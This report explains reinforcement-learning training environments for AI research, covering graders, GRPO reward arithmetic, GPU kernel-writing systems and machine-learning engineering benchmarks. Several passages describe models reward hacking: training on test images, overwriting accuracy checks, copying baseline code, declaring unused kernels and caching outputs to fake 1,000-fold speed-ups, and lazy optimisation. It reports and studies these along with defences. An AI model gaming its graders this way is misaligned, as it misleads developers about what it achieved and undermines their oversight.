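# Training environments for machine-learning research, and which AI capabilities arrive first

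## What a training environment is and why the choice of environments matters

A training environment is a simulated workplace in which an AI model practises some kind of work and receives a score for each attempt. Developers use them for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. Developers first train a large language model on text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. Reinforcement learning is a growing part of the next stage, called post-training. The model attempts a task, and a program or a second model scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make output resembling the better attempts more likely.

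The current wave of this training began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain. They gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. Developers have since added environments with software repositories, copies of websites, spreadsheets and office programs. Some environments now include AI research tasks, such as writing training code and making a training run faster.

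### One task and its parts

Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a file system or the state of an application. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores how fully an attempt met the instruction. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the environment, which is where the agent is and what it can do, and the task, which adds a goal. Other definitions are broader. Older reinforcement-learning theory includes the scoring rule in the environment, and Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, a software library for building environments, combines the task inputs, tools and scoring in one unit. The narrower sense is more useful here because it allows one environment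 to hold many tasks.

In one small machine-learning task, a language model has an hour to raise the accuracy of an image classifier, which is a much smaller model. The instruction is to improve on the classifier that a script called train.py produces and to save the best version in a named folder. The files are the script, a set of labelled training images and a short description of the data. The tools are a command line, a text editor and one GPU, the type of processor on which most AI models train. The language model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that shuts down when the hour ends. The grader is a separate program that runs the saved classifier on images the language model cannot access and returns the share labelled correctly.

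*MLAgentBench* (2023), an early test of language-model agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, includes a task similar to this one. In one logged attempt on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the agent read train.py, ran it unchanged and recorded a baseline of 52.53% test accuracy after five passes through the data. It then edited the script to raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, from 0.1 to 0.3. An attempt at a research task is mostly a long series of such steps, in which the agent uses the result of each run to choose the next edit.

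Environments built for training follow the same cycle. In OpenMLE-Gym, the collection of machine-learning tasks behind *Frontis-MA1* (2026), the agent submits a program and lists what the program needs to run. The environment runs the program in a sandbox and returns logs, error types and, if the submission is valid, a score from a hidden evaluator. The training software uses that score as the reward.

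The classifier task is verifiable, meaning that a program can check success reliably and with little compute. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) build on this in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They use performance on held-out data as the verifier and argue that a good verifier makes it worthwhile to update the model's weights instead of only improving its prompts.

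Reliable scoring takes work, though, because models can reward hack, which means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In the classifier task, the language model might find the test images and train on them, overwrite the program that computes accuracy, or write the correct answers into an output file. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One described models that search for a published solution or look through later versions of a code repository for the fix. A founder said that preventing such shortcuts takes many rounds of checking.

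Builders protect graders mainly by limiting what the agent can see or change. *GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for evaluating data-science agents, withholds the validation labels and the hidden test set. At the end it replays the chosen solution from raw inputs in a fresh environment and computes the hidden score once, so the agent cannot tune its work against that score. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a system that generates training environments automatically, assigns each task one evaluation file and can make that file read-only. A grader can also disqualify work that breaks a rule. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), where an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, a script that alters the validation data counts as a failure. A crash is also invalid, but a run that hits the 1,500-second limit still counts if it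 has already printed genuine validation results.

### How scores change the model

Whether to reinforce an attempt depends on how its score compares with the expected score. An accuracy of 62% is good if most attempts end at 55% and poor if most reach 70%. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for training agents, drops that network and compares the scores of several attempts at the same task.

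The model attempts the classifier task several times from the same starting point. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ: one raises the learning rate, another adds layers, a third breaks the script. GRPO takes each score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write this out as

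advantage = (score − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant),

where the constant only prevents division by zero.

Suppose the grader gives 1 to any classifier above 60% accuracy and 0 to the rest, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. The update makes the words and commands in the two passing attempts more probable and those in the six failing ones less probable. The method caps the effect of any one update on each word's probability, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference version of itself. Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the edit that raised accuracy. It takes many attempts for the useful edit to be reinforced more than the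 detour.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison and the computing time is wasted. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats a group with only failures as the more serious case, because the model has produced no success to learn from. A group with only passes at least shows that the model already has the skill.

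If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains both a pass and a failure, and so gives a signal, with probability 1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this to define a medium band of difficulty, with pass rates between 20% and 80%, in which at least 83.2% of groups should give a signal. That figure corresponds to groups of eight.

Environment builders accept much harder tasks than that. Several told Barber and Denain that they want a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Group size largely explains the gap between 2% and *DRIFT*'s 20%. At a pass rate of 2%, only about 15% of groups of eight contain a success, compared with about 73% of groups of 64. Large groups take a lot of compute for research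 tasks. A single comparison using 64 attempts at the classifier task can take up to 64 hours of GPU time, while most mathematics problems need no tools.

A task that the model always fails may still be worth including. One interviewee described a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, in which the hardest become learnable after the model has improved on the others. But a pass rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible, so builders rule that out by having a person solve it blind.

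Using the classifier's accuracy as the score, instead of pass or fail, makes ties rare but also adds noise. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so four classifiers at 61.9%, 62.0%, 62.0% and 62.1% receive the same advantages as four at 52%, 62%, 62% and 72%, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. In the *MLAgentBench* log, accuracy fell from 53.15% to 52.53% between the fourth and fifth passes of one unchanged script, so a difference of a tenth of a point may be luck.

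The same arithmetic explains why builders worry so much about reward hacking. A single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of nearly +8, far more than each success gets when many attempts succeed. If that success came from a trick, the update pushes the model strongly towards using it.

### Which parts of AI research a program can grade

Much of AI research does not resemble the classifier task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies. The list is modeled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI groups the tasks into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses to classify what OpenAI's researchers ask coding agents to do. The last column below is this report's inference from what each phase produces, whereas Epoch AI's ratings concern how far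 current AI automates each task.

| Phase | What it covers | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Very little: the value of a choice may show months later, and usually nobody tries the alternative |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little: whether a design runs, but hardly whether the idea deserves a test |
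| Build | Code and datasets | Much: whether tests pass, how fast code runs, how accurate the resulting model is |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Much: whether a run finished, how busy the hardware stayed, how quickly a fault ended |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Some: a planted bug has a known location, a surprising result has no answer key |
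| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Some: whether the figures match the logs, but not whether the reader learned what mattered |

The classifier task belongs to the build and run phases, with a little analysis when the language model reads its logs. The language model makes some choices during the hour, such as whether to change the learning rate or the network. But somebody else chose the dataset and the measure of success, and decided that a better classifier was worth an hour of GPU time.

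Even in the build phase, unit tests are an incomplete check. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests, though some are much better engineered than others. A developer can have a second model score the work against written criteria, which also makes it possible to grade designs and reports. The training then depends on how good the second model's scoring is, and the model being trained can learn to get high scores without doing good work.

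Developers' reports about their systems roughly fit this division. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, claims that its Claude models match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in choosing goals. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents write and that people still set research priorities. Both companies are describing their own products. OpenAI's measure is also weak evidence about planning, since a decision that redirects a team for months may take only a sentence to write.

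Epoch AI warns forecasters against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Environment builders have a similar incentive to choose tasks that are easy to grade, because they need a grader before they can train a model. If they do, models will get the most practice in building and running experiments and the least in deciding which ones to run.

### Testing with a task and training on it

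Developers can use the same task in three ways. They can use the classifier task as a test, or benchmark, to measure what a model can do without changing its weights. They can use it for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights by comparing attempts. They can also keep successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, while reinforcement learning needs several that differ in quality. Imitation therefore suits work where good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to write. Reinforcement learning is still the main use of training environments. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. Suppliers often cannot see how customers use the environments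 they buy, and one founder thought it would be hard to say how much of that use is generating example solutions and how much is reinforcement learning.

For the same reason, a test result does not show that a developer trained on such tasks. A model may do well on the classifier task because it was trained on hundreds like it, because its initial training text included thousands of CIFAR-10 scripts, or because skills from ordinary programming tasks carried over. The existence of an environment doesn't show this either, since a developer may have bought it only for testing. A statement from the developer is better evidence, as is a paper that reports the weight updates and compares the model before and after.

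Readers also need to know whether a developer trained on a task to interpret the score, because practice on the test's own tasks can raise the result without an equal gain in the wider skill. Luo and colleagues describe a long-standing pattern in reinforcement learning in which agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark fail badly after small changes to their surroundings. Transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task that were not part of the training, therefore has to be measured separately.

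Companies choose which environments to build on commercial grounds, and AI research competes with other uses of the money. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected most near-term growth in coding and in office work such as expense reports and customer records. Some companies are nevertheless investing in research skill. In its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), the environment supplier Preference Model describes its business as building automated machine-learning research engineering. The forum essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that leading researchers will increasingly work on capabilities that speed up further research, leaving publicly available models underdeveloped in unrelated tasks for a year or two.

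This report examines the claim that models improve most at what they are trained to do, and that developers can choose to train them in AI research. If enough developers do, models may become good at it before they gain many other abilities.

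## Writing faster GPU kernels

Several research groups have trained models to write GPU kernels, a narrow part of AI research, and have published their scoring rules and results. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU. A language model runs as a long series of such operations, so faster kernels let the same model do its work in less GPU time (Qu, Wang and colleagues, *CompoundingKernel*, 2026).

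Much of the gain comes from moving less data, because a GPU can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. Suppose a network multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative numbers to zero. Three separate kernels would write each intermediate result to main memory and read it back. Fusion combines them into a single kernel, which can do all three steps while the numbers are still in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Tiling cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the fast memory, so that the GPU can use each block several times before fetching the next.

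How much time a faster kernel saves on a training run depends on the kernel's share of the running time. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the run and becomes *s* times as fast, the run takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* of its former time. Doubling a kernel's speed shortens the run by 10% if the kernel takes 20% of the running time, but by only 0.5% if it takes 1%.

Writing good kernels takes people a long time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel crucial for running Transformers, the networks behind current language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. When NVIDIA released its Hopper GPUs, engineers needed two more years to adapt the kernel to them.

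Writing faster kernels suits reinforcement learning because a program can grade the result. The existing slow code defines the right answer, so the grader runs the old and new code on the same random inputs, compares the outputs and times both. Nobody has to write a model solution, which helps because there are few good examples to imitate. CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, makes up only 0.073% of The Stack, a popular collection of public code, according to Ouyang and colleagues. Speed is also a continuous measure, so two correct kernels can receive different scores.

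### From test to training environment

Developers at Stanford first released KernelBench as a test in December 2024, according to *Accelerating AI research that accelerates AI research* (Frye, 2026), a blog post for Modal, the cloud company that supplied the project's GPUs. The test contains 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse (Level 2) and 50 whole networks (Level 3). The model receives working code in PyTorch, the standard Python library for machine learning, and must return a faster replacement. The grader checks the replacement on five random inputs and then times it repeatedly.

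Because a kernel can be correct but slow, or fast but wrong, the main measure combines both requirements:

fast_p = (problems with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline) ÷ (all problems).

Results depend heavily on the baseline. PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, one operation at a time. Its compiler, torch.compile, is usually harder to beat because it first analyses the program and fuses many operations automatically. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 matched eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems. Ouyang and colleagues also returned error messages and timings to the model so that it could revise its code, which raised fast_1 from 12% to 43% on Level 1 and from 36% to 72% on Level 2 without further training.

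A test like this needs few changes to become a training environment. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that thresholds below 1 would be useful for training, since a kernel that reaches part of PyTorch's speed is worth rewarding. Frye reports that by 2026 other researchers were running KernelBench's evaluation inside reinforcement learning and search programs. According to AMD's documentation, *What is AgentKernelArena?* (2026), the company's platform compares kernel-writing agents under fixed conditions and can export the same scores as rewards, but it leaves the weight updates to outside software. Companies that sell training environments are now hiring for this kind of work too.

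### Scoring four attempts

Hugging Face's *kernrl*, an open environment with 89 problems ranging from matrix multiplication to ray tracing and cryptography, uses a simple rule to turn measured speed into the reward for updating a model's weights. Code that does not compile scores −0.5, and code that compiles but gives wrong output scores −0.25. A correct kernel that is *s* times as fast as the baseline scores *s* − 1, up to a maximum of 2. If it is slower than the baseline, it scores (*s* − 1)/2, which is negative.

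Suppose a model makes four attempts at writing a kernel for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The GRPO formula described earlier gives each attempt the advantage in the last column.

| Attempt | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −0.5 | −0.4375 | −1.18 |
| Compiles, wrong output | −0.25 | −0.1875 | −0.51 |
| Correct, same speed as the baseline | 0 | +0.0625 | +0.17 |
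| Correct, 1.5 times as fast | 0.5 | +0.5625 | +1.52 |

The average score is −0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the update reinforces only the last two attempts. Hugging Face designed the scores so that only a real speed-up earns a positive reward, but GRPO still reinforces the third attempt, which saves no time, because it scored above the average. Once most attempts are correct, the same attempt falls below the average. In a group that scores 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, for example, the update makes the three kernels that are no faster less likely.

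### Kevin-32B

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) turned KernelBench into a training environment. The team, from Stanford and the start-up Cognition AI, trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 180 problems from Levels 1 and 2. They timed the kernels on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. They tested the model on the other 20 problems from those levels and 80 new ones they wrote in the same style.

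A wrong kernel scores 0 and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed-up, so the four softmax attempts would score 0, 0, 1.3 and 1.8. The correct kernel that saves no time would get an advantage of +0.66, about four times its advantage under kernrl's rule. The team also tried giving credit for code that only compiled or ran, but the model then produced incorrect kernels that compiled.

Kernel engineers revise their code many times, so the team gave the model four rounds per attempt and returned the errors and timings after each one. The reward for a round is its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on, which encourages drafts that lead to good kernels later. If the first draft fails, the second is correct at half the baseline's speed (a score of 0.8) and the third is correct at 1.5 times the baseline's speed (a score of 1.8), the failed draft still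 earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.8 ≈ 0.61 from those two later rounds.

On the 100 test problems, the share with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the mean speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of eager PyTorch. These figures take the best of 16 attempts with eight rounds each, or 128 kernels per problem. For an average attempt, correctness rose from 11% to 46%, and speed, counting failures as zero, rose from 0.08 to 0.40 times the baseline. The best kernels from a version trained on single-round attempts, without practice at revision, were also correct on 82% of the problems, but their mean speed was only 0.85 times the baseline.

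The team had first tried smaller models, including one with 7 billion weights that often cheated by copying the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. They moved to QwQ-32B partly because a weak model may get a positive score only when it cheats. Longer training damaged QwQ-32B. The model always starts its reasoning with "Okay,", but after 40 steps it began to use openings such as "Okay Amigos", and later its output became repetitive nonsense. Changes to the update rule delayed this until about step 100.

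### Dr. Kernel and KernelGYM

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents KernelGYM, an environment built for longer training. It sends kernels to a pool of NVIDIA H100 GPUs and runs only one at a time on each GPU, because sharing a GPU would distort the timings. Each kernel runs in a fresh process, because faulty kernels often crash in ways that would otherwise spoil the next measurement.

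The team trained two open base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming. The models first learned to imitate 8,000 attempts that GPT-5 had made in KernelGYM, each five rounds long. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems from cudaLLM, an open collection, with three rounds per attempt. A correct kernel scored 1 plus its speed-up, which the team capped at 3 so that a timing error could not produce a huge reward.

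Liu and colleagues also corrected a flaw in GRPO. The average that GRPO subtracts includes the attempt being evaluated, so a rare success raises the average it is compared with. They instead compare each attempt with the average of the others. In the kernrl example, the other three attempts average −0.25, so the fast kernel beats them by 0.75, compared with 0.5625 under GRPO, before any division by the standard deviation. When the team compared the two methods, training with GRPO levelled off after about 200 steps, while the corrected method did better in every round.

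Cheating was a larger obstacle. An earlier model, AutoTriton, received no reward unless its code contained the marker that declares a Triton kernel, but it could meet that requirement with a kernel that the program never called. KernelGYM records which kernels run and marks an attempt as wrong if none do. Without this check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps. With it, the 14B model's cheating rate on Level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. That figure presumably includes only cheats that the check can detect, so the true rate may be higher.

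The main result is the share of Level 2 kernels that are correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch. For the 8B model, this share was 5.6% after imitation and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. The 14B model reached 25.6%, slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 26.7% and GPT-5 at 28.6%. It rose to 31.6%, passing both, when the team allowed more rounds than in training and showed the model its four best earlier versions of the kernel. Its share was 47.8% when the fastest kernel from any round counted. Choosing the fastest is fair in practice because a program can time every kernel, but the figures for GPT-5 and Claude do not include the extra rounds or the selection.

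Only 1.9% of the 14B model's Level 2 kernels and 3.6% of GPT-5's were 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile. On Level 3, 1.2% of the 14B model's kernels and 12.0% of GPT-5's were that much faster than eager PyTorch. The training brought a small model close to much larger ones on short sequences of operations, but not on whole networks.

### Lazy optimisation

A model can also earn reward without cheating while achieving little, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. In their example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left the rest of the computation to PyTorch. The result was correct and about as fast as before. The new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference.

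The problem showed up in training when the share of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps, while the share at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising. AutoTriton has a similar gap, with 30.6% of its Level 2 kernels passing the lower threshold and 9.2% passing the higher one.

Liu and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that training was unstable, because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. Discarding attempts with a large mismatch made training steadier but did not raise the ceiling. The other explanation was that the reward did not distinguish trivial changes from useful ones. The team therefore added a term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels:

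reward = 1 + speed-up + (time in the model's kernels ÷ total GPU time), for correct kernels only.

The summation kernel, at PyTorch's speed, earns about 2.00. A fused kernel that accounts for 86% of the running time earns 2.86 even if it saves no time. The team also discarded attempts with a share of running time below 30% and kept a growing fraction of those between 30% and 40%. Together these changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) uses the same reward formula.

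Kevin had dealt with the same habit more bluntly, by giving zero to any answer that still called PyTorch's ready-made operations. That rule also penalises some sensible choices, because NVIDIA's library for convolutions, a common operation in image networks, is so well tuned that leaving it in place is often best. One of the better kernels from Dr. Kernel's 8B model fused all the operations around a convolution and left the convolution itself unchanged.

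*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the measured speed-up with fixed milestones. A wrong kernel scores −1 and a correct one scores 1. The score rises to 2 if the kernel beats eager PyTorch by more than 5%, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile by more than 5%. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which covers AMD's GPUs, gives 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correctness and up to 1.5 for speed. Its speed term is 0.375 × (log₂ *s*)², where *s* is the speed-up, so small gains add little to the score. The table compares the scores for the same kernel, with each speed-up measured against that scheme's own baseline.

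| Scoring rule | Compiles, wrong output | Correct, same speed | Correct, 1.5 times as fast | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kernrl | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Kevin | 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | No stated limit |
| Dr. Kernel, without the time-share term | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Dr. Kernel, with the time-share term | 0 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 5 |
| CUDA Agent | −1 | 1 | 2, or 3 if it also beats torch.compile | 3 |
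| *AMDKernelVault* | 0.4 | 1.4 | About 1.53 | 2.9 |

Training compares each score with an average or expected score, so the gaps between columns matter more than the numbers themselves. Going from correct to 1.5 times as fast adds twice as much to the score as going from wrong to correct under kernrl's rule, but only a quarter as much under Dr. Kernel's original rule. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), which trains a model to write kernels for Ascend processors, gives even more weight to correctness. A correct kernel with no speed-up scores 0.90 out of a maximum of 1.30.

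The best evidence that these choices matter comes from an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who trained one version with the milestones as the reward and another with the raw speed-up. The two were correct on almost the same share of problems, 98.8% and 96.8%, but the first beat torch.compile on 96.8% of problems and the second on only 60.4%.

### Larger base models and stricter tests

CUDA Agent has the strongest published gain from kernel training among these systems. Dai's team, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started with Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. They generated 6,000 training problems by having a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations, then removed problems that were random, trivial or very slow to run. Seed1.6 worked with a command line, a file editor and a profiler, which shows where a program spends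 its time. It had up to 150 turns per attempt, and 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs checked and timed the results.

The first training run collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues think this happened because the model's original training text contained little CUDA code, so the model gave many of the necessary words very low probabilities and the updates became erratic. They solved this by training the model on single-round attempts, then having it imitate its own successful longer ones. They also trained the network that estimates expected scores before using it.

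Seed1.6 beat torch.compile on 27.2% of the 250 KernelBench problems, while the trained model beat it on 96.8%. Among correct kernels, the typical speed rose from 0.69 to 2.11 times that of torch.compile. Both models used the same tools, so the difference is mostly due to training. Claude Opus 4.5 beat torch.compile on 66.4% of problems and Gemini 3 Pro on 69.6%, but both models date from late 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them.

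There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. The figures count the fastest kernel from each attempt of up to 200 turns. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 92% for the three levels, while its results table gives 97%, 100% and 90%. The team removed training problems that were too similar to the test problems, but the cutoff was a structural similarity of 0.9, so close variants could remain.

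*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that several groups have independently found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness checks, and CUDA Agent's evaluation uses the original five random inputs. The paper also finds that current models rarely beat compiled code when arithmetic is the bottleneck, but do better against eager PyTorch when they can reduce memory traffic through fusion. These findings conflict with CUDA Agent's near-perfect score, and running CUDA Agent through the paper's stricter checks would help resolve the conflict.

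Training a stronger model from another developer produced a smaller gain. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning at Makora, a company that sells kernel optimisation. With one attempt per problem, correctness rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share of kernels faster than PyTorch's compiler rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. As with Kevin's average attempts, correctness improved much more than speed.

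Later work changes the problems the model practises on or the kind of code it writes. *KernelZero* (2026) trains a second model to propose new problems near the limit of the first model's ability, so that fewer groups are all passes or all failures. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) has an 8-billion-weight model write scripts that tell a compiler how to optimise a kernel. The model imitates good examples from a compiler's own search, then trains for correctness and speed. It writes a correct script at the first attempt about 91% of the time, though this is easier than writing the whole kernel.

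### Search with a fixed model

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use the computing time for search. The model proposes a kernel, a program measures it, and the best results become starting points for further proposals. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses Gemini models in this way. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%. On a very large training run, 1% is a lot of GPU time. The formula at the start of this section implies that the kernel took roughly 5% of Gemini's training time.

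*CompoundingKernel* shows what search could do by November 2026. Qu and colleagues at Amazon used Claude Opus 5.5, with fixed weights, on SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 problems for NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. An archive stores every correct kernel. One copy of the model reads the archive, picks a kernel to improve and suggests a direction, and other copies write and test the changes. On 11 November, the team's kernels held first place on the three public leaderboards it had entered, which covered 209 problems. On those problems, the kernels were typically 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimised PyTorch baseline.

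The archive keeps slow kernels too, since a new design may need many revisions before it overtakes the old one. On one problem, the best line of kernels went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed in 270 steps, though 76 of those steps left the speed unchanged or reduced it. The first 2% of tested kernels produced 81% of the total gain in score. The team concluded that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search more than the number of agents did. People approved repairs to the system, chose which kernels to submit and moved GPUs to problems where first place was within reach.

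Cheating is a problem for search as well, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times. The benchmark had reused the same input data in every timing run, so the agent stored the output of the first run and returned it in the later ones, and the kernel still passed the correctness checks. In NVIDIA's own agent runs on SOL-ExecBench, 14.5% of submissions were rejected for such tricks, according to Qu and colleagues. A person can delete a bad kernel that a search produces, but if the cheating happens during training, the model may already have learned to do it.

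Gains on single kernels also shrink in whole models. Poddar and Prasad (2026), in *KernelOPT*, ran a multi-agent search on all of KernelBench using H200 GPUs. Typical speedups over torch.compile were 1.40x on single operations, 1.15x on sequences of operations and 1.07x on whole networks.

A search has to be run and paid for again for every new kernel, and Baronio and colleagues cite an earlier system that cost about $15 per kernel. Training is more expensive at the start but improves each later attempt, and a developer can then run a search with the trained model. TTT-Discover, a Stanford project that Frye describes, combines the two by updating a model's weights while it works on a single problem. In January 2026 it won a public kernel-writing contest with a kernel for an operation used in protein-structure models. A model whose weights stay fixed during a search may still have been trained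 to write kernels before its release, so the success of search with Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

### Effects on other skills

The main evaluations of Kevin, Dr. Kernel and CUDA Agent test only kernel writing. They don't compare the trained model with its base model on other programming, running experiments or any other part of AI research. A direct comparison would take little work, since it only requires running both models on existing benchmarks.

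The evidence therefore shows transfer only to other kernels. Kevin improved on new problems of the same style. CUDA Agent improved on whole networks after training mostly on short combinations of operations, and Dr. Kernel's 14B model kept improving when given more rounds of revision than it had in training. But Kevin's speed-ups apply to fixed input sizes on one type of GPU, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the same Level 2 kernels, written by R1, beat PyTorch on 36% of problems on one GPU and 47% on another.

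Kernel training may have made CUDA Agent better at other programming work, because it practised reading error messages, editing files and finding bottlenecks, which programmers do in most projects. It may also have done harm, given that Kevin's language broke down under longer training. For now, the measured contribution of kernel writing to AI research is a saving in computation, such as Google's 1%. Anthropic tracks how well its own models can speed up a whole training program, which is a broader skill.

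## Machine-learning engineering tasks built and graded automatically

In a machine-learning engineering task, an agent receives data, starter code and a way of scoring results, and must produce a better model. The image-classifier task described earlier is a small example. These tasks cover more of a researcher's work than kernel writing does, because the agent must prepare data, choose a type of model, train it and decide what to change after each result. A program can still grade the outcome, but attempts are slow because nearly all of them involve training a model.

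### MLE-bench and MLGym

OpenAI released MLE-bench in 2024 to test agents on machine-learning engineering. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent submits predictions, and the grader awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the score passes that medal's threshold on the human leaderboard. According to *Praxist* (2026), 22 of the contests are of low complexity, 38 medium and 15 high. Many researchers use only the 22 low-complexity contests, a subset called MLE-bench Lite.

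The 13 tasks in MLGym, from 2025, are more varied. They include predicting house prices, captioning images, training a language model, learning simple video games and finding good strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each comes with working code whose score the agent tries to beat.

Scores on MLE-bench have risen quickly. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists published medal rates ranging from 29.3%, for a system built on DeepSeek-R1 and given 12 hours per contest, to 70.7%, for the paper's own system and one other, each given 24 hours. With 48 hours, the paper's agent won medals in 57 of the 75 contests, or 76.0%, in a single run. Extra time helps other systems too. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 35 contests within four hours and in 54 by the end, counting a contest if any of three runs earned one.

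Better models explain only part of the rise. Pro² Agent uses Gemini models with fixed weights. It first lists what is likely to limit the score, then searches for remedies and tests them one at a time. On MLE-bench Lite, its first complete solutions earned medals in 57.6% of attempts, compared with 12.1% for a simple coding loop using the same models. The published systems also differ in hardware and running time, and because the contests are public, the models' training data may include winning solutions.

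### Why slow attempts lead to weak solutions

In a paper first released in September 2025, Yang and colleagues turned MLE-bench contests into training environments for Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with only 3 billion weights. In each attempt, the model writes a short plan and a complete program, and the program's score on the contest's test data is the reward. Many sandboxes run programs at the same time, and the training software updates the weights as results come in, because waiting for the slowest program would leave most of the hardware idle.

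This arrangement favours quick programs. In one contest, the agent has to predict from the text of a request for free pizza whether a stranger will send one. The agent's programs got faster as training went on, until it settled on logistic regression, a simple linear method. This finished in under a second and scored 0.64, but slower methods scored higher.

Yang and colleagues explain the effect with an estimate of how many results each kind of program contributes:

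number of results ≈ probability of writing the program × training time ÷ running time of the program.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that runs for one minute and one that runs for ten. The estimate includes ten quick results for every slow one. If each quick result has an advantage of +0.3 and the slow one has an advantage of +1, the quick program gets a total push of 3, while the slow program gets a push of only 1 despite being better.

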